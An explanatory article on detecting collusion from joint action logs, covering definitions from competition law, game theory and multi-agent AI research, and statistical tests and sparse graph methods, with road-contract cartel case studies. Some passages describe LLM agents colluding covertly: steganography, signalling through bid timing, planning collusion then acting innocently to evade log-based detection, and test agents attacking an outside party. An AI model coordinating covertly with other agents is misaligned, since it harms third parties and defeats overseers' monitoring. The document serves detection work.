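# Inferring which agents depend on one another from joint action logs, and detecting collusion

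## What a joint action log records and what counts as collusion

Collusion detection means using records of behaviour to work out whether parties who should act separately are acting together. Competition authorities have long used it against cartels. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) report in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that regulators of wholesale electricity markets routinely screen bids and prices for coordinated withholding of capacity, and that procurement authorities screen tenders in a similar way. The same problem now arises with software agents, especially those that run on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Organisations already use such agents to answer customers and write code. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues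 (2026) expect these agents to deal increasingly with agents that other organisations run.

Often the only data available is a joint action log, a table with one row per round and one column per agent. Each cell holds that agent's action in that round, such as a bid, a price, a vote or a move in a game. Many logs also include the public information available in the round. They usually omit messages between agents, the reasoning behind a bid and the name of whoever runs each agent, which may be stored elsewhere or not kept at all.

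In an invented log extract, a website auctions advertising space every morning. It first publishes a forecast of busy or quiet traffic, and then four agents each bid high or low.

| Round | Forecast | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | busy | high | high | high | low |
| 2 | quiet | high | low | low | high |
| 3 | busy | high | low | low | high |
| 4 | busy | high | high | low | high |
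| 5 | quiet | low | low | high | low |
| 6 | quiet | high | low | high | low |
| 7 | busy | high | low | high | low |
| 8 | quiet | low | low | low | high |

### Dependence in eight rounds

An agent's marginal distribution describes how often it takes each action, regardless of what the other agents do. A bids high in six of the eight rounds, B in two, and C and D in four each. None of these counts looks odd, and C and D, taken individually, could each be choosing by coin toss.

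The joint distribution gives the frequency of each combination of actions. A and B both bid high in two rounds, both bid low in two, and in the other four A bids high while B bids low. Two agents are independent when the joint distribution is just the product of the marginals, for every pair of actions a and b:

P(a, b) = P(a) × P(b)

Multiplying the rates at which A and B bid high gives 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, or 1.5 of the eight rounds, but in the table, both bid high in two rounds. For C and D, the product is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, or two of the eight rounds, but they never both bid high.

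Correlation expresses this gap as a number between −1 and 1. With high coded as 1 and low as 0, it is the difference between the two sides of the equation for two high bids, divided by the product of the two agents' standard deviations. That gives (1/4 − 3/16) / (3/16) = 1/3 for A and B, and (0 − 1/4) / (1/4) = −1 for C and D. The other four pairs have a correlation of exactly zero. Zero correlation implies independence when each agent has only two possible actions, but not necessarily when there are three or more. For example, if one agent bid the middle amount whenever its rival bid either extreme, and the top amount otherwise, the correlation could be zero even though the rival's bid completely determined the agent's.

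The forecast explains the correlation between A's and B's bids. In the four busy rounds, A always bids high, so A's bid doesn't help predict B's, which is high twice and low twice. In the quiet rounds, B always bids low, so again neither bid helps predict the other. A bids high more often than B, and both bid high more often when the site expects visitors. This is called conditional independence, which means that once the forecast z is known, the two actions carry no further information about each other.

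P(a, b | z) = P(a | z) × P(b | z)

The forecast does nothing for C and D. Exactly one of them bids high in every round, busy or quiet.

A dependence graph has a node for each agent and links two agents when their actions remain dependent given the public information and the actions of all the other recorded agents. In the extract, the only link is between C and D. Conditioning on the other agents matters when influence passes along a chain. Suppose a fifth agent, E, copied D's bid most of the time. E's bids would then also tend to be the opposite of C's, but only through D, so anyone who already knew D's bid would learn nothing more about C's bid from E's. The graph would link C to D and D to E, but not C to E.

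The graph also depends on which columns the table includes. Removing the forecast column adds a link between A and B, even though neither agent's behavior has changed.

These calculations treat the frequencies in eight rounds as the true probabilities, which would be a mistake with a real log. Chance could easily produce a correlation of 1/3 over eight rounds. The pattern between C and D is harder to attribute to chance, since two fair coins land on opposite sides eight times in a row with a probability of only 1/256. But a search of six pairs of agents for any striking pattern will find one by chance more often than that.

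### What counts as collusion

A link between C and D is a pattern in the joint frequencies of their actions. Whether it counts as collusion depends on the definition, and the definitions in use differ on fairly basic points.

Under competition law, the question is whether the parties made an agreement. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell v Twombly* (2007) concerned what a plaintiff must allege under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American statute against conspiracies in restraint of trade. According to the opinion, the trial court's view was that parallel conduct alone is not enough, and that a plaintiff must also allege facts that tend to exclude independent, self-interested conduct. The justices, by seven votes to two, likewise required a context that suggests "a preceding agreement", according to Mondaq's *Court Rejects Traditional "No Set of Facts" Formulation of Conley v. Gibson*. What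 would prove such an agreement is less clear, and the law firm Faegre Drinker says the federal courts have struggled with that question.

Lawyers call the additional facts "plus factors", and a case about memory chips shows how much a claim can depend on them. Three manufacturers slowed the growth of their output when supply exceeded demand and prices fell. Samsung moved first, and its two smaller rivals followed a month later. According to a summary by Severson, another law firm, the plaintiffs alleged eight plus factors, but only one weighed even slightly in favour of conspiracy, and it did not make the claim plausible. An analyst with a log of the three firms' output might well have inferred links between them, and those links might have been real, but the court saw the smaller firms as following a market leader.

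European law is slightly broader, since the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) cover "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Firms may still adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, but, as Mondaq's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* explains, the law forbids direct or indirect contact between them.

Game theorists start from incentives, and an agreement is optional. When a small set of parties meets repeatedly and each can see what the others did, restraint can pay for everyone in the group, because the others can detect a cheat and punish it. Idowu and colleagues list the conditions that help: high stakes, barriers that keep newcomers out, and weak monitoring from outside. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned the idea into a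 formal definition for learning agents. They compare two joint policies, that is, two complete descriptions of how all the agents behave. Policy π′ is weakly collusive relative to policy π if every colluder is better off and every victim worse off:

U_j(π′) > U_j(π) for every colluder j, and U_i(π′) < U_i(π) for every victim i

Here U is an agent's expected payoff. The collusion is strong if, in addition, both policies are Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent would gain by changing only its own behaviour. Whether a policy counts as collusive does not depend on secrecy or intention, but it depends heavily on the comparison policy, which someone has to choose. The way C and D split the rounds might be collusive relative to fierce bidding but not relative to some other arrangement.

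Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that nobody knows whether language models have coherent payoffs. They also point to a security incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face. The agents' coordination harmed an outside party but left no agent worse off. Their definition therefore doesn't use payoffs. A group colludes if its members have communicated, if all of them then take an action that the operator regards as harmful, and if removing the communication would have stopped them. Testing the third condition requires re-running the agents under altered circumstances, which is often impossible, so the paper works with the first two. It classifies agents that act alike without communicating, or without hurting anyone, as coordinating rather than colluding.

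The communication requirement is fairly loose, because Rose and colleagues count indirect contact through intermediaries and observation of another agent's past actions. On a platform that publishes yesterday's bids, every agent meets the requirement by reading them. Whether behavior counts as collusion then depends almost entirely on the label "harmful", which is awkward to apply to single actions. D's low bid in round 1, for example, is harmless on its own and looks suspicious only alongside C's high bid.

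Other recent work explicitly allows for collusion without messages. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion as secret coordination that breaks the designer's rules and benefits the colluders at others' expense. This coordination can be tacit, arising from shared incentives or mutual adaptation. Reid and colleagues count as collusion any coordination strategy that agents discover while running, that furthers their goals, and that the platform's rules prohibit. They distinguish open discussion, adaptation to observed actions, and steganography, which is hiding messages inside innocent-looking behaviour. *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* uses much the same categories. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* has the loosest definition, under which an agent colludes if interaction with other agents leads it to depart from its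 assigned role, even if there is no joint gain and nobody is harmed.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, study agents that share one task, such as allocating software tickets, and measure the damage. Let F be the score that the whole system should maximise, x* the outcome under normal operation, x_S the choices of a suspect group S, and x_rest a reference set of choices for everyone else. The group is Δ-collusive if

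F(x*) − F(x_S, x_rest) ≥ Δ

If normal operation scores 20 and the group's choices bring the score down to 15, the group is Δ-collusive for any Δ up to 5. An auditor can compute this inequality, but two agents that are simply bad at the job would also count as collusive. The surrounding text does refer to a group that coordinates, and the paper pairs the score with a reading of the agents' conversations, on the ground that neither is sufficient alone. It found that agents made written plans to collude and then often chose innocent actions, so a log of actions would miss the plan.

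Each definition asks for something that the auction table lacks.

| Definition | Are messages necessary? | What an investigator must add to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Some sign of agreement or contact | Correspondence, meetings, other plus factors |
| Foxabbott and colleagues | No | Payoffs and a comparison policy; for strong collusion, payoffs from deviations nobody may have tried |
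| Rose and colleagues | Yes, but seeing past actions will do | Who could observe whom, and which actions were harmful |
| *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* | No | The designer's rules, who gained and lost, and what the agents concealed |
| Reid and colleagues | No | The platform's rules and each agent's goals |
| Nakamura and colleagues | No | The intended objective and a reference outcome |

### Five explanations for one link

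Suppose a much longer log confirms that C and D depend on each other. That dependence could have at least five kinds of explanation.

1. Both agents respond to the same public information. This was the story of A and B, and recording the forecast disposed of it. C and D might still be following some other announcement that nobody put in the table.
2. A hidden common source moves both. This is an unrecorded cause, such as a private signal or a shared model. C and D might subscribe to the same paid bulletin, with C set to bid high on its good days and D on its bad ones. They might also be a same-model pair, two separate deployments of one underlying language model, which respond to similar inputs in related ways.
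3. The agents react to each other's actions. The table does not show who bid first. If D can see C's bid before placing its own, it may simply decline to compete for a slot that C is chasing. When such reactions settle into a jointly profitable pattern without any agreement, the result is tacit coordination. Learning pricing algorithms are the standard example.
4. The agents, or the people who run them, have an agreement. The contact may have taken place before round 1. It may even sit inside the log, since Reid and colleagues note that agents can signal through the amount or the timing of a bid.
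5. One operator runs both identities. C and D may be two accounts of one advertiser, which has no reason to bid against itself. Software makes this cheap: Idowu and colleagues observe that a developer can copy an agent, or restart it in slightly altered form, at almost no cost.

Real cases can combine these. For example, two deployments of one model may also watch each other's bids, and an operator with two accounts may also have an agreement with a third party.

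The definitions classify some of the listed cases differently. Two copies of a model that never see each other's bids are only coordinating by Rose and colleagues' definition, but they satisfy Nakamura and colleagues' inequality if the loss is large enough. An agent that reads a rival's past bids and stops competing may be colluding under a platform's rules without doing anything an American court would call a conspiracy. An advertiser with two accounts has nobody to agree with, but *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* lists centralised control among the explicit forms of collusion.

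Finding which agents depend on one another is a separate task from judging why they do. The first is a statistical problem about the joint distribution of the columns. It is hard partly because there are so many candidate groups. Four agents form eleven possible groups of two or more, and twenty agents form over a million. Rose and colleagues therefore treat whether any group colluded and which group it was as separate questions. The dependence graph is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would determine it, but the reason for a link generally is not. A shared bulletin, a glance at the rival's bid, a deal between the two owners and a single owner with two accounts can each generate exactly the eight rows above, and can keep producing the same frequencies for as long as the auction runs.

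## Testing pairs of agents for unexplained dependence

The eight-round auction log was small enough to sort by eye. In a real log, the bids are usually amounts, the public information fills several columns, and some pairs of agents look related by chance. Economists who study rigged tenders have a routine for such logs, which Bajari and Ye (2003) applied to road contractors in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*. It works the same way on any log of numerical actions. Suppose the advertising site now has 20 agents, and each bids an amount every morning for 500 mornings.

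### Correlating the residuals

The analyst first chooses the action variable. Raw amounts are often a poor choice because a few huge contracts can dominate the results, so Bajari and Ye divided each bid by a government engineer's estimate of the job's cost. The test for each pair uses only the rounds in which both agents acted, so it misses pairs that take turns staying out. The analyst can partly fix this by treating participation as a separate yes-or-no action.

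Next comes a regression for each agent, which is a formula fitted to predict its actions from the public variables:

x_it = α_i + β_i · z_t + e_it

Here x_it is agent i's action in round t, z_t is the list of public variables (the forecast, the day of the week, the number of slots on sale), and the coefficients β_i measure how strongly the agent responds to each. The residual e_it is the part of the action that the public variables do not predict.

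The choice of z matters more than any later step. Leaving out the forecast would make every pair of agents that respond to it look linked, as it did with A and B. Using a formula of the wrong shape has a similar effect, such as fitting a straight line when the agents all double their bids above some level of traffic. But z should contain only what agents could know before they acted. The morning's winning price should be left out because it depends on the bids. Among mornings with the same winning price, if one agent didn't bid that price, another must have, so including it can make independent bidders look linked.

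Bajari and Ye encountered the missing-variable problem. Their early regressions omitted the share of a firm's previous work that it had done in the same state, and many pairs of firms failed the tests. When they described the pattern to contractors in plain language, the contractors immediately pointed to familiarity with state regulations. Adding a variable for this familiarity eliminated most of the failures.

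The third step is to compute the correlation r between two agents' residuals over their shared rounds. Even independent agents will rarely produce exactly zero, so the analyst needs to know how far from zero chance can take them. Fisher's z transformation gives an approximate answer:

Z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

If the true correlation is zero, Z has a roughly normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of shared rounds. Multiplying Z by √(n − 3) gives a score that falls outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time when the agents are independent. With 500 shared rounds, the standard deviation is 1/√497, or about 0.045, and the threshold for |r| is about 0.09. With five, the threshold is about 0.88.

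The formula holds only if the rounds are independent, and with learning agents they often are not. An agent that bids above its prediction today may well do so tomorrow, and two such agents can drift in the same direction for weeks without any connection. Suppose each agent's residual has a correlation of 0.8 with its residual from the day before. The 500 rounds then carry about as much information as 110 independent ones, and the threshold rises to about 0.19. Adding each agent's previous action to its regression removes much of this drift.

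### Correcting for the number of pairs

Twenty agents form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If all the agents are independent and the analyst tests each pair at the 5% level, the tests will wrongly flag about 9.5 pairs on average, and publishing that list would accuse several innocent agents.

The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests. Each pair is now tested at an error rate of 0.05/190, or about 0.00026. This raises the limit on the score from 1.96 to 3.65 and the threshold on the correlation from about 0.09 to about 0.16. The chance of any false link among the 190 pairs is then at most 5%.

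The corrected threshold misses more real links. A pair with a true correlation of 0.12 crosses the uncorrected threshold about three times in four, but the corrected one only about one time in six. A milder correction, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false links among those reported. It uses each pair's p-value, which is the probability that independent agents would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as the one observed. The analyst sorts the 190 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × k/190, where k is its place in the list, and reports every pair up to that point. This is often the better choice for a first look at a log, because a few false leads do less harm than an empty list.

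### Actions that are not numbers

Correlation has no meaning for moves such as rock, paper and scissors, which have no order. Mutual information replaces it. It compares the joint distribution of two agents' actions with what independence would give, summing over every pair of actions a and b:

I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) × log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

The result is in bits and is zero only if the two agents are independent, so it also detects dependence that leaves the correlation at zero. In the eight-round log, C and D share 1 bit because one bid determines the other. A and B share 0.12 bits.

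A mutual information estimate from a finite log can't fall below zero, so when two agents are independent, chance errors can only push it up. Over 500 rounds, two independent agents with ten possible actions each will show about 0.12 bits on average, and two with three actions each will show about 0.006. The estimate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce in the same log.

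Shuffling provides that baseline. The analyst randomly reorders one agent's column while keeping the other's in place, recomputes the mutual information, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of all arrangements, including the original, that score at least as high as the original. A Bonferroni correction for 190 pairs requires at least 3,799 shuffles, because with fewer the p-value can't reach the corrected threshold of 0.00026.

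To allow for public information, the analyst shuffles only among rounds in which that information was the same. For A and B, the analyst shuffles B's bids among the busy mornings and separately among the quiet ones. Every shuffle gives 0.12 bits again, because in each group of mornings one of the two agents never varies its bid, so the apparent link disappears. For C and D, two of the 36 possible arrangements reach a full bit, the recorded one and one in which D always matches C. The p-value is therefore 1/18, slightly above the usual 5% threshold even before any correction for testing six pairs.

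Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, used mutual information between players' actions as a sign of collusion. They report that it detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, where everyone moves at once. The measure should rise with the level of collusion. Suppose two partners each play every move a third of the time, so that each player's own record looks random. If one partner's move always follows from the other's by a secret rule, their moves share 1.58 bits of mutual information. If that partner follows the rule only half the time and plays at random otherwise, their moves share 0.33 bits.

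Bonjour and colleagues extended the method to poker and report that it was also effective there. Poker is a harder setting because players hold hidden cards and act in turn. A sensible player folds more often after somebody else raises, so even honest opponents' actions share information. The threshold therefore has to be based on background dependence, the dependence found among agents that nobody suspects, rather than on independence.

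### What competitive bidding implies

Poker players see one another's moves, but bidders in a sealed tender do not. Bajari and Ye start from a tender for a public contract in which the lowest bid wins. Each firm knows its own cost, and everyone knows the public facts z that affect costs, such as each firm's distance from the site and how much other work it has on. A firm that bids b with cost c expects a profit of

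(b − c) × P(all rival bids exceed b)

A higher bid earns more if it wins but is less likely to win. The firm chooses the bid that best balances the two, and this choice depends only on z and the firm's own cost. If the private parts of the firms' costs are independent, the bids must also be independent once z is known. The residual correlation is used to test this conditional independence.

Their other property is exchangeability, which means that only costs distinguish one firm from another. If two firms swapped their distances and workloads, they would also swap how they bid. Bajari and Ye derive this from their model having exactly one equilibrium, in which two firms in the same position must behave the same way. Firms that bid less aggressively against each other than against outsiders would violate exchangeability. In the regression, exchangeability requires the two firms' coefficients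 to be equal, β_i = β_j, and a standard test checks this.

*Missing Bids* points out that Bajari and Ye's approach assumes independent private values, meaning that one firm's cost estimate carries no information about another's. If several firms bid on a job that involves digging through unknown ground, their errors in estimating the soil may be related even if the firms have never spoken. Exchangeability requires even more. Two advertisers may react differently to a traffic forecast because one sells umbrellas and the other sells software, so a difference in coefficients is weak evidence unless the analyst has measured nearly everything that separates the agents.

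Bajari and Ye applied both tests to 450 bids on 138 contracts for seal coating, a cheap way of resurfacing roads, in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. Of the 23 pairs of firms that bid on the same contract at least four times, four failed the conditional independence test at the 5% level, when about one would be expected to fail by chance. Three of those pairs rarely bid on the same contracts and mostly worked in different submarkets, so only firms 2 and 4 remained suspect, with a correlation of −0.52 over 67 contracts. One pair, firms 2 and 5, failed the exchangeability test.

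The negative correlation fits a scheme in which one firm bids high to let the other win, but part of it may come from the method. The regression gave each contract its own constant to absorb anything that raised all the bids on that job. This forces the residuals within each contract to add up to zero, so if one is high, the others must on average be low. With k otherwise independent and equally variable bidders, this alone creates a correlation of −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three bidders, the most common number in this market. The constant can't fully explain the results, because firms 2 and 5 had a correlation of only −0.15 in the same regression, but zero was probably the wrong benchmark. With 20 agents on a site, the effect shrinks to about −0.05.

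There was another reason to suspect the two flagged pairs. The owner of firm 2 had gone to prison for bid rigging in the 1980s, and the owner of firm 5 had paid a fine for rigging bids with firm 2. But when Bajari and Ye calculated the profit margins implied by competition and by collusion, the margins under competition were much closer to what two industry veterans considered plausible. They regard the failed tests as a way to pick candidates for a closer look.

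Later users have been just as cautious. Aryal and Gabrielli (2015), in *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?*, ran the tests on bids for Californian highway contracts and flagged 15 of 413 bidders. Only four remained when they also considered which firms tended to bid on the same jobs. They called detection from bids alone "perilous" and used the flagged firms only to estimate what a collusion-proof auction would cost.

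A pass is just as hard to interpret. Bajari and Ye imagine a cartel of every firm in the market, in which each member works out its competitive bid and then submits 1.1 times that amount. The bids remain independent and exchangeable, so the cartel passes both tests even though the customer pays 10% too much. In 2003 they knew of no documented cartel that had deliberately passed both tests.

### The road builders of Ticino

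A cartel in Ticino, an Italian-speaking canton of Switzerland, comes fairly close. From January 1999 to March 2005, the canton's road builders rigged practically every contract under a written agreement of thirteen articles. They met every week to decide who would win each job. Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026), in *Swimming in Dark Water*, estimate that the cartel raised prices by at least 45%. Because every firm in their data belonged to it, they know whether each pair of firms colluded, which researchers in this field almost never know.

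They had 1,060 bids on 183 rigged contracts, plus 229 bids on 40 contracts from the year after the cartel collapsed. They regressed the logarithm of each bid on four measures of cost: the firm's own distance from the site, its backlog of work, the distance of its nearest rival and the smallest backlog among its rivals. Each firm had its own coefficients, and there was a separate constant for each firm and for each contract. They then tested every pair of firms with at least five contracts in common, using a t-test on the correlation. This test differs little from Fisher's z.

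| Period | Test | Pairs tested | Competition rejected | Not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | Conditional independence | 103 | 17 | 86 |
| Cartel | Exchangeability | 103 | 34 | 69 |
| After the collapse | Conditional independence | 47 | 4 | 43 |
| After the collapse | Exchangeability | 26 | 14 | 12 |

All 103 pairs in the cartel period were colluding, but the residual test missed 86 of them. Its 17 rejections were more, but not many more, than the five or so expected by chance.

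Only four pairs failed both tests. The paper's summary of the combined results lists 56 pairs that failed exactly one test and 43 that failed neither, but it appears to swap the two numbers. Seventeen pairs failed one test and 34 failed the other. Those counts include the four pairs twice, so 47 pairs failed at least one test, 43 of them failed exactly one, and 56 pairs passed both.

Imhof and colleagues also did not correct these counts for multiple testing, because they wanted to know whether the tests could find a cartel at all and a correction makes misses more likely. With the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, only two of the 103 pairs still fail the conditional independence test, and 18 still fail the exchangeability test.

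The cartel's rules explain much of this. Each firm had to calculate a full bid before the meeting, and any firm below the agreed price then raised its bid. The losing bids, known as cover bids, needed a justifiable cost for every item. The agreement also steered jobs towards firms that were close to the site and short of work, and such firms would tend to win under competition. In one of the paper's regressions, a one-unit rise in the logarithm of distance cut a firm's odds of submitting the lowest bid by about 62%, while each extra cover bid since its last win raised those odds by only about 5%. The order of the losing bids also followed distance. Once the regression had accounted for costs, the residuals showed little trace of the agreement, much as with the imaginary cartel that multiplies everything by 1.1.

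Sixteen of the 17 significant correlations were negative, as expected if some firms bid high so that others could win. But these regressions also had a constant for each contract. With nearly six bids per contract, these constants alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2.

Imhof (2017), in *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*, had already tested the same cartel and found that 89% of pairs passed conditional independence and 68% passed exchangeability. He then kept only the contracts that one firm of the pair had won while the other submitted a cover bid. On these contracts, 69% of pairs failed the independence test, which he took as evidence that the test can detect bilateral agreements. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because choosing contracts this way creates a negative correlation by itself. One of the two bids is always the lowest on the contract, and the other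 is usually ordinary. With six independent bidders whose bids follow the same normal distribution, the correlation in such contracts would be about −0.4. The 69% would be more informative if compared with the failure rate for competitive contracts chosen the same way.

After the cartel collapsed, exchangeability failed for 14 of 26 pairs, a larger share than during the cartel, although the firms were supposedly competing. Imhof and colleagues urge caution about this period because the sample is so small, and many of these pairs had fewer than ten contracts in common. The results are still a problem for a rule of thumb that Imhof proposed in 2017, that an authority should consider a deeper investigation if at least half the pairs fail one of the two tests. In the 2026 figures, 47 of 103 pairs failed at least one test during the cartel, too few to meet that threshold, while 15 of the 26 pairs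 that went through both tests did so afterwards, enough to meet it.

Imhof and colleagues attribute the misses to an unusually sophisticated cartel. They still recommend cost-based tests, but alongside simpler screens that look for odd patterns in the spread of bids within a tender, which they think would probably have caught this cartel. They add that statistical screening can help an authority judge whether a whistleblower's story is credible and how many other firms and contracts the scheme involved, since the whistleblower may have attended only a few meetings or worked on a few projects.

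## Recovering the whole dependence graph with sparse regression

Pairwise tests find too many links because dependence spreads along chains, as when agent E copied D and so seemed linked to C. Suppose another chain runs from A through B to C. Each agent bids high or low, coded +1 and −1, and each direct link has the same strength, a coupling of 0.8:

P(a, b, c) ∝ exp(0.8ab + 0.8bc)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the formula makes neighbours more likely to match. A and B then have a correlation of 0.66, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of 0.8. A and C have a correlation of 0.66 × 0.66, or 0.44. With 20 agents and 500 rounds, the Bonferroni threshold was about 0.16, so the tests would almost certainly link A to C. If all 20 agents formed one long chain with 19 direct links, the tests would flag about 70 pairs.

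Regressing A on B and C together solves the problem. The log-odds of a high bid by A, meaning the logarithm of P(high)/P(low), are

1.6 × b + 0 × c

A bids high 83% of the time after a high bid by B and 17% of the time after a low one, whatever C does. *Structure Learning in Graphical Modeling* (Drton and Maathuis, 2016) gives the general rule that each weight in this type of model is twice the coupling, so it is zero exactly when there is no direct link.

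In a finite log, the estimated weights of C and every other unconnected agent would be slightly above or below zero. The analyst needs a way to set these small weights to zero without comparing every possible graph, since 20 agents allow more than 10⁵⁷ of them.

### One regression for each agent

Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, avoid that search by finding each agent's neighbours separately. For agent i, they choose the couplings θ_ij that minimise

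(1/n) Σ_t ln[1 + exp(−2 x_it s_it)] + λ Σ_j |θ_ij|, where s_it = Σ_j θ_ij x_jt

Here j runs over all the other agents, and x_it and n are the actions and the number of rounds, as before. The first part is the ordinary logistic regression loss, which is small when the others' actions predict agent i's action well. The second part is the L1 penalty, which adds λ for each unit of coupling. To allow for public information, the analyst can add a constant and the public variables to s_it without penalising them.

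The penalty produces exact zeros because it increases by λ per unit as soon as a coupling moves away from zero. If agent i bids high half the time, moving its coupling with agent j away from zero initially improves the fit at a rate equal to their correlation, so the coupling can only start to grow if that correlation is larger than λ. A penalty on squared couplings would barely increase near zero, so it would leave nearly every coupling slightly above or below zero.

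In the three-agent chain, suppose λ is 0.1 and the log is unlimited. B enters A's regression first because it has the larger correlation with A, 0.66. Once B is included, C would improve the fit by only 0.066 per unit of coupling, less than the penalty of 0.1, so C's coupling stays at exactly zero. But the penalty also shrinks the real coupling between A and B from 0.8 to 0.64. To estimate how strong the links are, an analyst should refit the regression without the penalty, using only the selected neighbours.

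The separate regressions can disagree, as when A's includes D but D's leaves A out. The "and" rule keeps a link only if both regressions include it, and the "or" rule keeps it if either does. Banerjee, El Ghaoui and d'Aspremont (2007), in *Model Selection Through Sparse Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, compared the rules on simulated data with 30 variables. The "and" rule did slightly better when 5% of the pairs had a true link, while "or" seemed the better choice at 40%. An analyst about to name suspects will usually prefer "and" because it is stricter.

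For agents with more than two actions, Ravikumar and colleagues outline a version with several weights per pair of agents. In rock-paper-scissors, each pair has four weights, and the penalty applies to them as a block, so either all four are zero or the pair has a link.

### Amounts and the inverse covariance matrix

When the actions are amounts, the analyst can start from the residuals of the earlier regressions on public information. Linear regression replaces logistic regression, and the rest of the procedure is the same. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) introduced this version. The lasso is linear regression with an L1 penalty.

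There is also a way to estimate the whole graph at once. The covariance matrix Σ lists how each pair of agents varies together. If three agents' amounts are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and the same correlations as in the chain, the inverse of Σ, called K, is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.79 | −1.19 | 0 |
| B | −1.19 | 2.58 | −1.19 |
| C | 0 | −1.19 | 1.79 |

A and C have a correlation of 0.44, but their entry in K is zero. The reason is in the formula for the normal distribution, in which the probability density is proportional to

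exp(−½ Σ κ_ij x_i x_j)

where κ_ij is an entry of K and the sum runs over all pairs of entries. If the entry for A and C is zero, no term contains both of their amounts. Once B's amount is fixed, the formula splits into one factor that involves only A and another that involves only C, so the two are conditionally independent. K also contains the regression weights. A's weight on B is 1.19/1.79, or 0.66, and its weight on C is zero.

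Simply inverting the covariance matrix S computed from a log would give no exact zeros. The graphical lasso therefore looks for the matrix K that maximises

ln det K − tr(SK) − λ Σ |κ_ij|

The first two terms measure how well K fits the data, assuming the data are normally distributed. det is the determinant, and tr(SK) is the sum of the diagonal entries of S times K. The last term is the L1 penalty again.

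Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, solve this with a loop. They add λ to the diagonal of S to get a matrix W. For each agent in turn, they run a lasso regression of that agent on the others using the covariances in W, then write the covariances implied by the regression back into W. They keep cycling through the agents until W stops changing. Because the regressions share one matrix, they can't give conflicting results about a link, so no "and" or "or" rule is needed. Even in 2007, a problem with 1,000 variables took about a minute.

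With 20 agents and 500 rounds, the penalty is convenient but not necessary. The analyst could invert S directly and test each pair's partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after removing the linear effects of the other 18 agents. Fisher's z still works, with n − 21 in place of n − 3 to account for those 18 agents. But when there are more agents than rounds, S has no inverse, and the analyst needs a penalty or some other restriction.

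If the amounts are not normally distributed, a zero in K rules out only a remaining straight-line relationship. Drton and Maathuis describe a partial remedy, estimating the correlations from ranks, for amounts that would be normal after stretching or squeezing each column's scale. Moderate departures from normality may not matter much. When Meinshausen and Bühlmann added noise with occasional extreme values to ten simulated data sets of 500 observations each, the share of false links rose only from 0.8% to 1.4% under the "or" rule and from 4.8% to 5.2% under the "and" rule.

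### When the graph comes out right

Ravikumar and colleagues prove that, if the rounds are independent and a few other conditions hold, the probability that their method finds every link with the correct sign approaches 1 as the log grows. One of the other conditions is that an agent's true neighbours are not near-duplicates of one another. If B and C always bid the same, no regression can determine which of them A depends on.

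A second condition, called incoherence, limits how well an agent's neighbours can predict its non-neighbours. Roughly, when any non-neighbour is regressed on the true neighbours, the absolute values of the weights must add up to less than 1. In the chain, C's weight on B is 0.66, so A's regression meets the condition. Meinshausen and Bühlmann use a similar condition for amounts and show that every graph without loops satisfies it.

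It can fail in fairly ordinary situations. Suppose B and C bid independently, and two other agents bid a blend of their amounts, with all four amounts having a variance of 1:

A = 0.4B + 0.4C + noise
D = 0.6B + 0.6C + noise

A and D have no direct link, but D's weights add up to 1.2. D's column combines B's and C's amounts, so in A's regression, one weight on D incurs a smaller penalty than separate weights on B and C. The lasso therefore includes D, and more rounds don't help. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that when such a sum exceeds 1, the chance of excluding every false neighbour goes to zero as the log grows, at penalty levels that would otherwise work. A's weights add up to only 0.8, so D's regression correctly leaves A out. The "and" rule would delete this false link and the "or" rule would keep it. *Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (Ghoshal and Honorio, 2017) avoids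 the incoherence condition, but only because it uses the same regressions to find a game's equilibria rather than its links.

In the same example, B and C bid independently, yet the correct dependence graph links them, with a partial correlation of −0.60. On mornings when D bids a given amount, a high bid by B usually comes with a low one by C, because the two bids must add up to roughly the same total. An investigator could easily mistake the negative correlation for a sign of cover bidding. Comparing the graph with the pairwise results can help prevent this mistake, because a link between two agents whose plain correlation is zero may just mean that another agent is reacting to both.

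The remaining conditions concern the size of the log and the strength of the links. If p is the number of agents and d is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has, the proof requires

n > L × d³ × ln p

where L is a constant that depends on the other conditions. Adding agents is cheap, since going from 20 to 400 only doubles ln p. Adding neighbours is expensive. In a chain, no agent has more than two, but in a ring of ten agents that all depend on one another, each has nine, and d³ is about 91 times as large. In a log like the one from Ticino, where every firm belonged to the cartel, the assumption of few neighbours may simply be false.

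The weakest link the method can reliably find has strength proportional to √(d ln p / n), so finding links half as strong takes four times as many rounds.

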